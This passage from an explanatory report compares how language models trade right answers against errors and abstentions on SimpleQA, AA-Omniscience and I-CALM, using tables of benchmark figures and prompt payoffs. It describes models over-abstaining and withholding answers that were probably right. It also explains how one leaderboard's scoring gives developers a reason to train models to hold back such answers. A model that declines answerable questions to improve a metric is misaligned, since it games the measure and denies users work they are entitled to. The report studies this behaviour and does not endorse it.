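In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from earlier sections. The figures come from OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5, which reports the model's test results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

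If the two models were otherwise alike, then for every 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 51 that o4-mini would have answered. o4-mini would have answered two of those 51 correctly, or about 4%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be from about 2% to 6%. The 4% estimate is close to the 5% threshold of the laboratory in the earlier example.

But the models probably aren't alike, since GPT-5-thinking-mini is newer and may know more facts. If it could have got 30% of the questions right by answering all of them, it withheld 8 right answers per 100 questions, not 2. The 2026 test avoids this problem by comparing GPT-5-mini with itself under two prompts. In that test, about 9% of the extra answers were right, more than twice the share that the 2025 comparison suggests.

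OpenAI didn't disclose the training rewards for either model in its 2025 announcement. It cited its specification, which ranks admitting uncertainty above making a confident error, but several kinds of training could teach a model that ranking, so the comparison can't show what caused the drop in errors.

### A leaderboard with an error penalty

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a factual test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the error penalty is 1. Abstentions and partly right answers score zero.

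The grading gives no credit for a guess that is labelled as one. In one of the grader's examples, the question is who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment about fake barns. The response is that the model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the grader counts the response as an abstention. It also counts any refusal as an abstention, so a safety refusal on a health question would look like a gap in the model's knowledge.

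When the test launched, one of the 36 models abstained on 58% of questions, and no other model abstained on more than 35%. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a future version could halve the penalty.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right. This rate is easy to misread because a model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 1 abstention would have a rate of 90%, while a model with 1 wrong answer and 99 abstentions would have 1%.

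The table therefore shows results as a percentage of all questions. Most of the wrong-answer figures are the published accuracy minus the net score. The split for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from its net score and hallucination rate, and GPT-5's from its accuracy and hallucination rate. All figures are approximate.

| Test version | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
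| 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| 1 | GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

The first two rows are from the launch in November 2025, when Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score. In later results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro and only about 1 fewer right answer. If the two models knew the same facts, few of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to give would have been right, as in OpenAI's comparison. GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro in Artificial Analysis's published results, but it also gave many more wrong answers.

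The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon scores higher with an error penalty of 1, but Fable 5.1 would score higher with any penalty below about 0.54. The laboratory, whose penalty is about 0.05, should therefore prefer Fable 5.1 if the same pattern holds for hypotheses.

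Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on this version, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three. It therefore got at most about half of the questions right, and abstained or was only partly right on roughly half or more. Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and got about 59% right. Choosing a model by hallucination rate alone could therefore mean giving up many right answers.

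### How a leaderboard can encourage abstention

Kalai and colleagues complained that the main leaderboards reward guessing, but one of those leaderboards now partly penalizes it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's overall ranking of models. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the overall score, and avoiding hallucinations (100% minus the hallucination rate) counts for 5%.

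Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on another 25. With these weights, replacing an abstention with an answer raises the overall score only if the answer has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right. An error penalty of 2 would set the same threshold.

The formula can also fail to reward knowledge. For a model with Fable 5.1's results, replacing one abstention with a right answer would leave the overall score about the same, because accuracy and the hallucination rate would both rise. The hallucination rate would rise because the same number of wrong answers would be divided by fewer questions. A developer who trained models to rank well would therefore have a reason to make them withhold some answers that were probably right.

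### Do models decline the questions they would get wrong?

A high abstention rate is useful only if the model declines the right questions. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* by forcing models to answer questions that have definite answers, unlike those in AbstentionBench.

From these results they estimated the Refusal Index, a rank correlation between how likely a model is to decline a question and how likely it is to answer it wrongly. They use "refusal" to mean abstention, and they caution that the index may not apply to safety refusals. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline a question that it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The table shows results for four of the 16 models on SimpleQA.

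| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 60% | 6% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 39% | 42% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 34% | 50% | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 6% | 85% | 0.52 |

Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines half of them. If it declined at random, it would withhold 25 right answers. Under Pan and colleagues' statistical model, it would withhold about 20 with GPT-4.1's index, about 16 with Claude Sonnet 4's, and none with a perfect index. Even the best of these models would therefore lose many right answers if it declined often.

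Of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at choosing which questions to decline, but it declined so many that it gave the fewest right answers. A model's judgement about what to decline can vary separately from how often it declines. A developer could therefore improve that judgement without making the model decline more often, and a user who makes a model more cautious won't necessarily improve its judgement.

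A model's family predicted the index better than its size or accuracy, neither of which predicted it well. The Claude models and most of the Qwen models did better than their accuracy would predict, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. Pan and colleagues think differences in training data and methods are the likely cause, but they couldn't compare those methods directly.

Models were worse at choosing between guessing and declining when the prompt included a text that didn't settle the question. Across five open models, the average index was 0.48 on ordinary questions based on Wikipedia. It fell to 0.32 when the researchers mixed in questions about texts that didn't contain the answer, and to 0.24 when they mixed in questions about texts that contradicted each other. Models may therefore be especially poor at choosing which inferences beyond their training data to withhold,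 since no text states those answers either. But the study didn't test texts that support a conclusion without stating it, and all 16 of its models date from 2024 and 2025.

### Can a user change the threshold?

Pan and colleagues gave each model four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. The most cautious prompt told the model to decline rather than risk a wrong answer, and six of its ten worked examples were abstentions. Across the five models in this comparison, the abstention rate varied about four times as much as the Refusal Index, relative to their averages. The prompts therefore changed how often the models declined much more than how well they chose when to decline.

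In the training experiments described earlier, changing the reward for abstaining hardly changed how often models answered. Prompts can have a much larger effect, though it is hard to predict. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, after telling them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. GPT-5 mini gave fewer than half of the right answers it could give when forced to answer every question.

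I-CALM uses a more detailed prompt. It includes a request for a confidence score, the points for each outcome and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. With these points, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the model is more than 70% likely to be right.

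With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. Per 100 questions, it gave about 9 fewer right answers and about 32 fewer wrong ones than it did with a plain prompt. Only 64.5% of its answers were right, so many must still have fallen short of the stated threshold. When the researchers removed the points from the prompt, it answered 76% of the questions. When they kept the points but stopped asking for a confidence score, it answered only 25%.

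Zong and colleagues then tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, without the five principles. Forcing the model to answer showed how many right and wrong answers it had withheld. The thresholds in the table follow from the payoffs.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
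| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% |

Increasing the penalty for wrong answers 100-fold made almost no difference, although the model should then have answered only when it was virtually certain. Increasing the reward for right answers 100-fold should have made it answer nearly everything, but it still declined two-fifths of the questions it would have gotten wrong. The reward for abstaining had the largest effect, but the model still answered some questions even when abstaining was rewarded 40 times as much as a right answer.

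GPT-5 mini therefore responded to the stated points without working out the best policy from them. Having any penalty seems to have mattered more than its size. The same model almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues' prompt said that errors carried no penalty. In Zong and colleagues' tests, a penalty of 1 also produced more abstentions than a penalty of 0. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so this explanation is tentative.

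### Asking for speculative answers

These results suggest that someone who wants speculative answers should tell the model plainly that wrong answers carry no penalty. Stating a large reward for right answers may not be enough. A general instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain could make a model withhold almost all its answers, as it did with Llama-3-8B.

A user can also ask for a best guess and a confidence score after the model has abstained, as Zong and colleagues did. With the full I-CALM prompt, about one in five of the guesses that GPT-5 mini had withheld were right, which is well above the laboratory's 5% threshold. Its confidence in the wrong guesses was mostly between 10% and 40%, with a peak near 30%, so it didn't present them as established facts.

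GPT-5 mini was recalling facts on this test, and its guesses would probably be right less often if it had to explain a new result. A prompt also can't recover an idea that training has made the model very unlikely to produce, and it may not get past a safety refusal. The laboratory could start with results whose explanations it has found but not published. It could ask the model for several explanations of each result, with a confidence score for each explanation, and count how often those rated at 10% or 30% are right. Those counts would help it decide which of the model's new hypotheses to test.
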